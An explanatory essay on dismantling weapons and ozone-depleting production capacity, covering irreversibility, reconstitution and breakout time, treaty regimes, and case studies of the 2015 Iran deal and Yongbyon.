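# Dismantling Dangerous Industrial Capacity: Irreversibility, Rebuilding Time and Credible Commitment

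## What states give up when they give up a capability

Dismantling dangerous industrial capacity means taking apart the plants, materials and working organisations with which a state could make something harmful. It differs from destroying the harmful things the state has already made, and is rarer. Russia has diluted bomb uranium into fuel for power stations, the United States closed its germ-weapon laboratories, and governments on several continents have torn down or altered nerve-gas plants. Others have shut factories that made ozone-destroying gases. Those gases were never weapons, but there too, stopping production was not enough if the owner could start again the following year.

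### Stocks and the capacity behind them

A stock is a quantity, such as a number of warheads or tons of nerve agent, while a capacity is a rate, the amount a state could make in a year. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and a plant that can make 20 a year. If it scraps every warhead but keeps the plant, it can rebuild its arsenal in five years. If it scraps the plant too, it must first build a new one, and the five years begin only when that plant works. If it scraps only the plant, it is as dangerous as before, but it can no longer add warheads or easily replace those that age.

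Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divide a nuclear weapons capability into the explosive material, the missiles and aircraft that deliver the weapon, and the people and infrastructure of the weapons complex. They regard the ability to make the material as the key element. Few states would agree to give up all their delivery vehicles, because nearly all of them can also carry conventional weapons. Knowledge is even harder to give up. A government can close an institute, but Mayhew and colleagues think it virtually impossible to eliminate what its staff knew, particularly as the science of nuclear weapons is now old.

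Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use capacity, meaning plants, materials and skills that serve both a permitted purpose and a dangerous one. Nuclear warheads have no civilian use, so a treaty can simply forbid them, and any warhead an inspector finds is a violation. A fermenter in a vaccine factory is not evidence of a violation by itself, because the danger depends on what the operators grow in it, and they could change that after an inspection. Tearing down the factory would end the uncertainty about its use, but it would also end its vaccine production, and the owners and their customers would have good reason to object.

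Governments have therefore tended to reserve dismantlement for installations whose main purpose was the dangerous one. Dismantlement means taking a plant or weapon apart so that nobody can use it again without rebuilding it. Governments have sometimes accepted conversion instead, which means altering a plant so that it does permitted work and can no longer easily do the dangerous work. Ordinary civilian plants mostly stay open under verification, which means inspection and measurement that show whether a state is keeping its commitment.

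### Nuclear weapons

Fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the amounts from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, which are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Obtaining this much material is the slowest and most expensive part of most weapons programmes.

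Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin extremely fast, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly before passing it to the next, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent.

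Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and most of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. The plant must remove roughly 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent, which is reactor grade, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. These figures ignore the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste. Measured in separative work, the industry's unit of effort, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A large civilian enrichment plant could therefore produce weapons material on a large scale, whatever its owners intend.

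Plutonium, the other route, hardly occurs in nature. It forms in reactor fuel when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it must then be separated chemically. Workers chop up the used fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium with solvents. They do this by remote control behind thick shielding because used fuel is intensely radioactive. The industry calls this reprocessing, or plutonium separation. France and Russia, among others, do it on a commercial scale to make new reactor fuel, so here too a peaceful plant and a military one look much alike.

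The last step is making the pit, the shaped metal core of a warhead, which conventional explosives compress until a chain reaction runs away. The metal is usually plutonium, which is poisonous, can catch fire in air and changes density as it warms and cools. Workers cast and machine it through gloves in sealed boxes. Unlike the earlier steps, this one has almost no civilian use, so a pit factory is an obvious thing to dismantle. But much of the factory's capability depends on the practised skill of its staff, which they take with them when they leave.

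The main treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began signing on 1 July 1968. It took effect in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Under the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, a state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises never to make or acquire one and to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to pursue negotiations on disarmament "in good faith". Article IV protects every party's right to produce nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

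The treaty therefore bans the weapon but leaves most of the capacity alone. A party may run an enrichment plant as long as inspectors can account for the uranium. Any party may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it would still have its centrifuges when it left. For anyone worried about rebuilding, this is probably the treaty's largest gap.

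Washington and Moscow meanwhile bargained over their own far larger arsenals. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles, and from START I in 1991 onwards they cut their long-range missiles and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues trace the notion of irreversible disarmament to these talks. The treaties specified how each side had to destroy a missile or launcher so that it could not return to its old use, and let the other side check. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, which still made permitted missiles, to see that no forbidden ones came out. The treaties covered delivery vehicles but did not require either side to close its warhead plants. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

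### Germs and poisons

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its 189 parties (Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit, 2025) undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to "destroy or divert to peaceful purposes" any they have. The convention has no separate article on production plants, so it has no procedure requiring states to declare them, close them or show that they are gone.

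The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to which a state could show that it has given up a capability. Its four-person support unit organises meetings and collects the forms in which governments describe their own laboratories, vaccine factories and past weapons work. No more than 113 parties have submitted one in any year so far. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

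The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly for technical reasons. The security organisation NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, which makes such a system hard to design. Negotiators worked on a binding protocol through the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group began meeting in 2023. By its August 2026 session it had agreed about nine-tenths of a draft report, but it decides by consensus, and Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions. It next meets on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Richard Guthrie argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the convention nonetheless deserves much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

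Chemical weapons have a much stricter regime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which dates from 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, created a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and has separate rules for production plants and stocks. *Article V*, in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires each party to close every chemical weapons production facility within 90 days of joining, begin destroying them within a year and finish within ten years of the treaty taking effect. The party must accept inspectors and monitoring instruments on site and pay for the whole process.

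Conversion is allowed only as an exception, in cases of "compelling need" and with the approval of the other parties. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. This test is sensible but relative, because a plant that meets it is still about as threatening as the chemical industry around it. In a country with a large chemical industry, that may be a fair amount.

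By August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. Fourteen states had declared 97 production facilities, of which 74 had been destroyed and 23 converted.

For the rest of the chemical industry, the convention sorts chemicals by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers those with some legitimate uses but no large-scale trade. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals, and the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025.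 Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of any other, though none ever has. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can block such an inspection.

All these figures depend on honest declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that it had declared everything. The OPCW also documented many later chemical attacks in Syria and traced some of them to government forces. In 2026, under a new government, Syrian authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs while OPCW inspectors checked the work, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*.

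### Ozone-destroying gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and industrial cleaning fluids. *Progress in Ozone Protection*, a US government poster, also lists packing "peanuts". The two most important CFCs are CFC-11, which was mainly used to blow the bubbles into insulating foam, and CFC-12, which was the standard coolant. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) explains that factories usually make the two together from carbon tetrachloride. The gases are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the chlorine destroys ozone. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

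Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force at the start of 1989. The first version only limited CFCs. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 banned them completely, gave developing countries ten extra years and created a fund to help them, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. Every country has since ratified the protocol. Its parties report their production every year, license imports and exports of the controlled gases, and face limits on trading them with countries outside it.

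The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund serves developing countries that produce and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person a year, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *The Montreal Protocol*. It pays for work such as converting factories and training technicians, and a committee with equal numbers from richer and poorer countries decides how to spend the money. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, with US$4.5 billion in financing, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. None of the weapons treaties has anything on this scale for buying out an industry.

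Even so, the dual-use problem came back. Since 2010 the protocol has banned CFCs worldwide for uses that release them into the air, but it does not limit the production of CFCs or other controlled gases as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators had assumed that this production would shrink and that plants would leak only about 0.5 per cent of what they made. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that production grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that plants typically leak 3.6 per cent. They estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Factories making some of the controlled substances are therefore still running legally, with staff who know how to operate them.

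The neighbours and rivals of a state that gives up a capability need to know more than how many warheads it has scrapped or buildings it has demolished. They need to know the rebuilding time, or how long the state would take to get the capability working again if it changed its mind. They also need some reason to believe that the arrangement will last, because a later government may have to keep the promise.

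## Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Diplomats call disarmament that will last "irreversible". Governments have used the word in agreed texts since the 1990s without agreeing on what it means. It is more useful to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, meaning how much time, money and difficulty it would take to undo a step. The literal meaning would exclude nearly all disarmament, since a state that has built a weapon can build another.

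### How the word spread

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a US-Russian working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that guard against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Both countries were scrapping thousands of warheads, and their treaties did not cover the uranium and plutonium recovered from them. Irreversibility therefore meant only that neither side would build new weapons from material it had declared surplus to military needs, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. In May 1995 the presidents asked for further measures, including regular exchanges of data on warhead stocks. Russia ended the group's work that autumn, as warhead stocks had proved too sensitive, but work on the surplus uranium and plutonium continued under separate agreements.

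The word then entered the agreements made at the NPT's review conferences, which are held roughly every five years. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, the fifth of which applied the principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and to related arms control and reductions. In 2010 they agreed a 64-point action plan, and its second point committed them all to apply irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out the treaty. A rule about material from old warheads had become a principle for the whole treaty, but neither text defined it, so governments could use it as they liked. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons in an irreversible manner, and in 2022 the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, announced that its status as a nuclear power was irreversible.

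The NPT's parties still recalled the need to apply the three principles at a preparatory session in 2024, according to a United Nations working paper. The review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, and one intermediate draft of its outcome document included a clause reaffirming the principles. That draft had 93 operative paragraphs and the next had 45, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *One Day To Go*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the document forward for adoption, chiefly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031. The parties' most recent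 agreed wording on irreversibility therefore still dates from 2010.

### A scale of cost and difficulty

The research group VERTIC made the first serious attempt to define irreversibility in practical terms, in a study for the Swiss foreign ministry. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) began with the Oxford English Dictionary, where an irreversible thing is one that "cannot be undone". No disarmament meets that definition, so they adapted the law professor Cass Sunstein's approach to environmental harm and placed steps on a scale from easy to reverse to very hard and expensive to reverse. Since even steps at the high end can be reversed, they suggest that "unarmed" may be a better word than "disarmed" for a state that has taken them.

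Short of abandoning nuclear technology altogether, a state near the high end would have taken six measures:

- destroyed the fissile parts of its dismantled warheads;
- disposed of all its other weapons-usable material;
- eliminated, disabled or converted the plants that make pits and assemble warheads;
- eliminated or severely disabled its enrichment and reprocessing plants;
- placed all its fissile material under international safeguards;
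- eliminated its nuclear delivery vehicles or converted them to other roles.

Disablement puts a plant out of action without tearing it down, and it can be slight or severe. The steps North Korea took at its Yongbyon nuclear site, for instance, aimed to delay a restart by only about a year. The severe kind on this list, as Cliff and colleagues describe it, is damage so thorough that building a new plant would be easier than repairing the old one.

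One study illustrates the range of possible end states with an invented country that has 129 warheads, military and civilian centrifuge plants, and a reactor and reprocessing plant for making plutonium. At level one, the country dismantles every warhead and stops making material for weapons. It has then literally disarmed, but it keeps the pits in storage and could put them back into warheads. At level two, it destroys the pits. At level three, it also destroys its stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear plants, but it may keep enriching uranium for power stations. At level four, it closes its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones, and has to import its reactor fuel. At level five, it gives up everything nuclear, including its reactors.

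These levels track fissile material and leave out pit factories, assembly plants and missiles. Cliff and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that material is the biggest obstacle to making a bomb. That is reasonable, although any real case would be messier than the ladder suggests. They also point out that the value of a step depends on what the state has left. Closing an enrichment plant achieves little if the state still has plenty of bomb uranium, and the same is true of closing a pit factory if it still has a warehouse full of pits. This is probably the most useful idea in the study, because nobody can judge how much demolishing a plant achieves without knowing what stocks remain.

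The order of dismantlement also affects how easily it can be reversed. If a state leaves its plants and stocks until after it has scrapped its last warhead, a new government that changes course a year later would still have most of the state's capacity. Cliff and colleagues therefore recommend closing plants and disposing of material while warheads are still being dismantled.

### One step and a whole programme

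If the value of each step depends on the others, irreversibility is a property of the whole package as well as of its parts. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) distinguishes the irreversibility of the package from that of each activity. One activity is more irreversible than another if undoing it takes more time and resources. For example, a state can blend a stock of highly enriched uranium down to a lower enrichment, ship it to another country, or lock it in a store under seals. All three put the material out of use, but the last is far easier to undo because the state only has to break the seals.

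Muti and colleagues argue that the sealed store could still be part of a highly irreversible programme. If the state also cuts back or dismantles its centrifuge plants and removes the equipment for turning uranium into metal, it must rebuild several things before it has a weapon, and outsiders have several chances to notice.

What Cliff and colleagues say about stocks qualifies this example. If the uranium in the store is already weapons grade, the state does not need centrifuges for its first few bombs and lacks only the metalworking equipment. If the uranium is nearer 20 per cent, the state would probably want to enrich it further, and the loss of the centrifuges matters a good deal. The steps in a programme therefore have to block the routes that the state would actually use, and counting them is not enough.

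### Inspection, law and intention

Diplomatic texts often mention verification alongside irreversibility, and people confuse the two. Storing bomb uranium in a vault under cameras and seals may be perfectly verified and very easy to reverse. A state could also demolish a plant in secret, without its neighbours knowing. When North Korea announced in 2018 that it had destroyed its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri, it invited foreign journalists but no technical inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues note that the country is now suspected of rebuilding the site.

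Cliff and colleagues write that inspectors can detect rearmament and perhaps deter it, but cannot prevent it. Inspections can still make irreversible steps easier to accept because, as Muti and colleagues explain, a state that expects to catch a cheating rival early has less reason to keep spare capacity of its own. A state that has to hide its cheating from inspectors may also need to build secret plants instead of using existing ones, which takes longer and costs more. Muti and colleagues recommend that long-term inspection focus on the parts of a programme that a state could most easily restore.

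A treaty's legal permanence is separate from the physical irreversibility of what it dismantles. The NPT has no end date, but any party may withdraw from it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no end date either, and the two sides destroyed every missile it covered, but it collapsed in 2019 and both now plan to deploy missiles of that kind again. Conversely, the silos that Washington and Moscow destroyed under START I were not rebuilt when that treaty expired in 2009. Treaty terms can limit the effects of withdrawal somewhat. Cliff and colleagues cite an international commission's proposal that, under a future treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, inspections should continue even in a state that withdraws. But *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that treaties draw their strength from political authority and continued support, and that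 three failed conferences have weakened the NPT although its legal force is unchanged.

Finally, irreversibility depends on a lasting wish not to rearm. This wish is separate from technical capacity, since a government that could build weapons within months may have no interest in them, while one that would need ten years may badly want them. Cliff and colleagues left politics to a companion study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but they explain that the technical side still matters because, if a new leadership or a grave threat removes the wish, the remaining barriers are mostly technical and financial. How hard they are to overcome depends on what earlier governments dismantled.

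### Ford's objection

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, objects to the word "irreversibility" and to much of the thinking behind it. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". Since people built nuclear weapons from scratch once, he argues, they could do it again, and the second time would be "vastly easier" because everyone knows that it is possible and many people understand the basics. He thinks a 2022 conference report was too generous in suggesting that a state could achieve irreversibility even by eliminating all fissile material and abandoning nuclear fission. He adds that it makes no sense to demand the impossible as a moral duty.

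Ford accepts that one can sensibly ask how hard, slow and expensive rearmament would be. He objects that these are matters of degree, while the word "irreversibility" seems to rule out any answer that begins "it depends". Cliff and colleagues had dropped the strict meaning 13 years earlier, so on this point they and Ford disagree mostly about vocabulary. They also give a practical reason why the degree matters. Neighbours who can estimate how long a state would need to rebuild can plan around that estimate, and five years gives them far more room than five weeks.

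The point about the second build is stronger, but it mainly concerns knowledge. Knowing that a bomb works saves research, but it does not supply the uranium, the centrifuges or the pit factory, and some practical skills fade when nobody uses them. Even so, Ford is right that dismantlement can delay rebuilding only so long. Mayhew and colleagues recall that the United States produced its first weapons in about four years, starting with almost no nuclear industry and very little prior knowledge. A rich state making a similar effort today could presumably do at least as well, so dismantlement can delay such a state by years but probably not by decades.

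Ford also doubts that irreversibility is always desirable. States arm because they feel threatened, and in his view a state that cannot rearm in the face of an existential threat has entered something like a suicide pact. He argues that some reversibility has even helped disarmament. After the Cold War the United States kept a reserve of retired but intact warheads in case relations worsened, and he thinks it would otherwise have cut its deployed weapons more slowly and perhaps stopped sooner. He also fears that the run-down state of US warhead production has encouraged Russia and China to build up. The reserve example is persuasive, but the United States kept thousands of weapons throughout, so the example is weaker evidence about a state giving up all its weapons. He supports the claim about Russia and China with timing and plausibility, but both countries had other reasons to build up.

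His last objection is that disarmament advocates focus on clauses and inspections, although disarmament depends mostly on politics. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear weapons efforts as they moved from military rule to democracy. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal as apartheid ended and the communist threat that had worried its government disappeared. Ford is surely right that such political changes come first. But they do not always last, so it matters what a hostile later government would inherit.

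### Confidence against feasibility

Negotiators therefore need to ask how much irreversibility they can get. In a 2025 study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew and colleagues divide disarmament into nine steps and estimate how much each would slow a state trying to make ten or more weapons.

| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft | Limited | Fairly easy to reverse |
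| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Technically easy to reverse |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Months to a year if a pit factory still works, otherwise years |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years for 10 to 100 pits |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years |
| Dispose of weapons-usable material | Significant | At least two to five years |
| Destroy or disable military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years, less if civilian plants remain |
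| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure given |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | Significant | Five to ten years or more, for a few dozen weapons |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and one cannot simply add them up, because a state could rebuild several things at once. The authors expect the steps to achieve more together than separately, though.

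The steps near the bottom of the table give the most confidence and are mostly the hardest to negotiate. Mayhew and colleagues expect countries that depend on nuclear power to resist the last step strongly, and doubt that any negotiation could secure it. Intrusive inspection can also be hard to negotiate. When Russia diluted bomb uranium for sale to the United States, American monitors could watch much of the process but not the dismantling of the warheads. Washington had insisted for a time on more access, which could have made the deal impossible. However, inspectors may find it easier to confirm that a known plant is gone than to check how its owner uses it, so the most drastic step can be among the easiest to verify.

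Mayhew and colleagues discuss what Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams call the "irreversibility paradox," in which the same security fears make states want firm guarantees from others but insist on flexibility for themselves. A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to reverse, but fewer states may join without one.

Mayhew and colleagues held 16 confidential interviews and ran an anonymous survey to find out what governments think. Three of the five recognised nuclear powers and 14 states without nuclear weapons took part. With so few nuclear powers, one official's answer can change the results, so they are best read as a sample of opinions. Most respondents wanted legally binding, verified treaties, and no state without nuclear weapons would accept anything less for closing military enrichment and reprocessing plants. Officials saw some value in political declarations, but one described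 them as "instantaneously reversible".

The states disagreed more about what to give up and who should pay. Those without nuclear weapons split evenly on whether to restrict enrichment and reprocessing, while two of the three nuclear powers favoured restrictions. Two-thirds of the states without nuclear weapons thought the disarming countries alone should pay for verification, but all three nuclear powers thought other states had an interest in contributing. The respondent from one nuclear power said a change in national policy would make any of the proposed arrangements for surplus material reversible.

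## Reconstitution time and what lengthens it

The delays that Mayhew and colleagues attach to each step of disarmament are estimates of reconstitution time, which is the time from a state's decision to rebuild a capability it has given up until that capability works again. Pilat (2024) writes in *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that the usual ideal has been to make rebuilding at least as slow and costly as producing a new weapon. Outsiders seldom learn when a state decided to rebuild, so they tend to count from the first visible work, which can make rebuilding look faster than it was.

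Breakout time is narrower than reconstitution time. It covers only how long a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon with its existing plants and stocks, and leaves out the work of turning that material into a weapon. Warning time is the reconstitution time that remains once others notice the rebuilding. If a state needs 24 months to rebuild and its neighbours notice after nine, they have 15 months of warning. Better inspection would give them more, even if rebuilding took just as long.

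Latency is the ability to make a weapon fairly soon without possessing one. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry can have latency without ever having had a weapons programme to reconstitute.

### The longest chain

Suppose a state has scrapped its warheads and wants to rebuild them. In this invented example, it needs 6 months to obtain fissile material, 18 months to rebuild a pit factory and 24 months to train staff. If it starts all three jobs on the same day, it will be ready to make warheads after 24 months, because training the staff takes longest.

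If a treaty had required a more thorough demolition, so that the factory took 23 months to rebuild instead of 18, the state would still be ready after 24 months. Extra demolition delays the state only if rebuilding the factory takes longer than the 24 months needed for the staff. If the factory took 30 months, 12 more than before, the state would be ready only 6 months later.

When tasks must be done in sequence, their durations add up. If the staff can learn only in the finished factory, the state needs 18 months to build it and another 24 to train them, or 42 in all, and each extra month of construction adds a month to the total. Reconstitution time is therefore the length of the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence, which project managers call the critical path. Dismantlement increases reconstitution time only if it lengthens that chain or makes another chain longer than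 it.

Demolishing something other than the bottleneck can be useful as insurance, since all the figures are guesses. If the state could bring back retired workers and have them ready in 10 months, the factory would become the bottleneck, because it takes 18 months to rebuild.

A state that has kept a stock can skip whole chains of rebuilding work. If it still has enough finished pits, it needs no new material, pit factory or factory staff, and the 24 months shrink to the time it takes to assemble warheads. Keeping only the raw material would save no time here, because the material was not the bottleneck, but it could save years for a state with no enrichment plant.

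Finally, a state may have two routes to the same capability, such as enriching uranium or producing plutonium for a weapon. It needs only one, so the quicker route sets the reconstitution time, and closing the slower one adds no delay.

### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran has never possessed a nuclear weapon, so its negotiations with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China concerned how fast it could make the material for one. In 2013 it would have needed two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Enriching the gas to 20 per cent had already taken about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

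Iran diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20 per cent under an interim deal in 2013. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. Its technical terms, published by the European External Action Service as *Annex I*, limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. It also had to stop enriching at Fordow, an underground plant, for 15 years.

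The limits on centrifuges and stocks were both needed, because a large stock would have left Iran little enrichment to do even with few centrifuges, and many centrifuges could have built up a new stock quickly. According to US officials, the limits together raised the breakout time to about a year, and the deal would have kept it there for at least ten years.

Some of the steps were much easier for Iran to undo than others. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016), inspectors certified before the deal took effect in January 2016 that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges. Iran did not have to destroy them, and it stored them with their pipes and electrical equipment in a hall at Natanz, the site where it continued enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors monitored the hall continuously.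 Iran could take machines out to replace broken ones, and if it abandoned the deal it could reinstall the rest.

Iran also got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. This was harder to reverse, because Iran could replace the uranium only by running its centrifuges again.

The most permanent step was at Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have made plutonium. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, so that inspectors could confirm the vessel was unusable. Iran also agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium, and to send the used fuel abroad.

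Arak, however, was part of the slower plutonium route. The reactor had been years from completion, and Iran had no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. The concrete therefore did not affect the one-year estimate, which was based on uranium, but it helped ensure that plutonium would not become the quicker route while the uranium limits were in force.

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects several of the estimates that followed, and The Jerusalem Post reported the 2023 estimate.

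| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim deal | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | US director of national intelligence |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | US State Department official |
| 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, US Defense Department |
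| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The estimate fell from a year to about a week in little more than three years. In June 2020 Iran was running only about 1,000 more of its old centrifuges than the deal allowed, plus several hundred advanced ones. But its stock of enriched uranium had grown to 1,088 kilograms, more than three times the limit. It later enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent, which takes little further work to bring to weapons grade. Israeli and American attacks in 2025 and 2026 badly damaged the enrichment sites, but Iran may still have enough of this uranium for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

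State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that going back to the limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not to the full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Iran could have put those machines back in storage, but its engineers would still have known how to run them.

The longest-chain rule also complicates the usual account of what the deal achieved. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for the other steps in making a weapon and could carry them out while it enriched the uranium. On those estimates, Iran was about a year from a bomb even when its breakout time was two or three months. Raising the breakout time to a year made enrichment take as long as the other steps, but hardly changed the total time.

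The added time was still valuable because it lengthened enrichment, which inspectors could monitor by visiting the plants. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran could more easily hide the later steps. If Iran had secretly done some of the weapon work in advance, enrichment would have become the bottleneck and the deal would have delayed a bomb by months. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response.

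### How analysts estimate breakout

For a basic estimate, analysts divide the separative work still needed to reach weapons grade by the amount the centrifuges can do in a year. For example, a hypothetical plant that needed 12 months to make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would need about 4 months if it started with enough reactor-grade uranium, or about 5 weeks if it started with enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Analysts then allow for the time it takes to rearrange the centrifuges and for material lost along the way.

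Several of these inputs are uncertain. The output of Iran's oldest centrifuge is fairly well known from more than a decade of inspection reports, and the United States reportedly has a set for testing. Iran's advanced machines have no comparable record. Analysts also have to guess how many machines would break and how quickly Iran could install more. They often choose pessimistic values, so many published figures are closer to the fastest plausible time than to the most likely one.

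The assumption that Iran would use its declared plants is more doubtful. The US government long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. If it did, a figure based on Natanz would be of little use for estimating when Iran would have a bomb. The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability. A State Department official told the Service that the figure had been useful for structuring the talks and had become "an important political yardstick" for judging the deal.

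Estimates of the time to a finished weapon vary even more. In April 2022 the State Department put the remaining weapon work at about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said it would take "several months" without explaining his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a bomb. The Arms Control Association adds that a state would be unlikely to provoke its enemies for one untested weapon, and that making material for several would take longer.

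These numbers do not measure intention. Iran's breakout time shrank by at least half between 2019 and mid-2020, while the US government kept reporting that Iran was not working on a weapon.

### Yongbyon

No breakout attempt by Iran is publicly known, so those estimates can't be checked against events. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, outsiders estimated how long a restart would take, and North Korea later carried one out. A small reactor there makes about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth. North Korea shut it down under a 1994 agreement and restarted it when that agreement collapsed in 2002. Cliff and colleagues write that the speed of this restart led negotiators to ask for disablement that would take about a year to undo.

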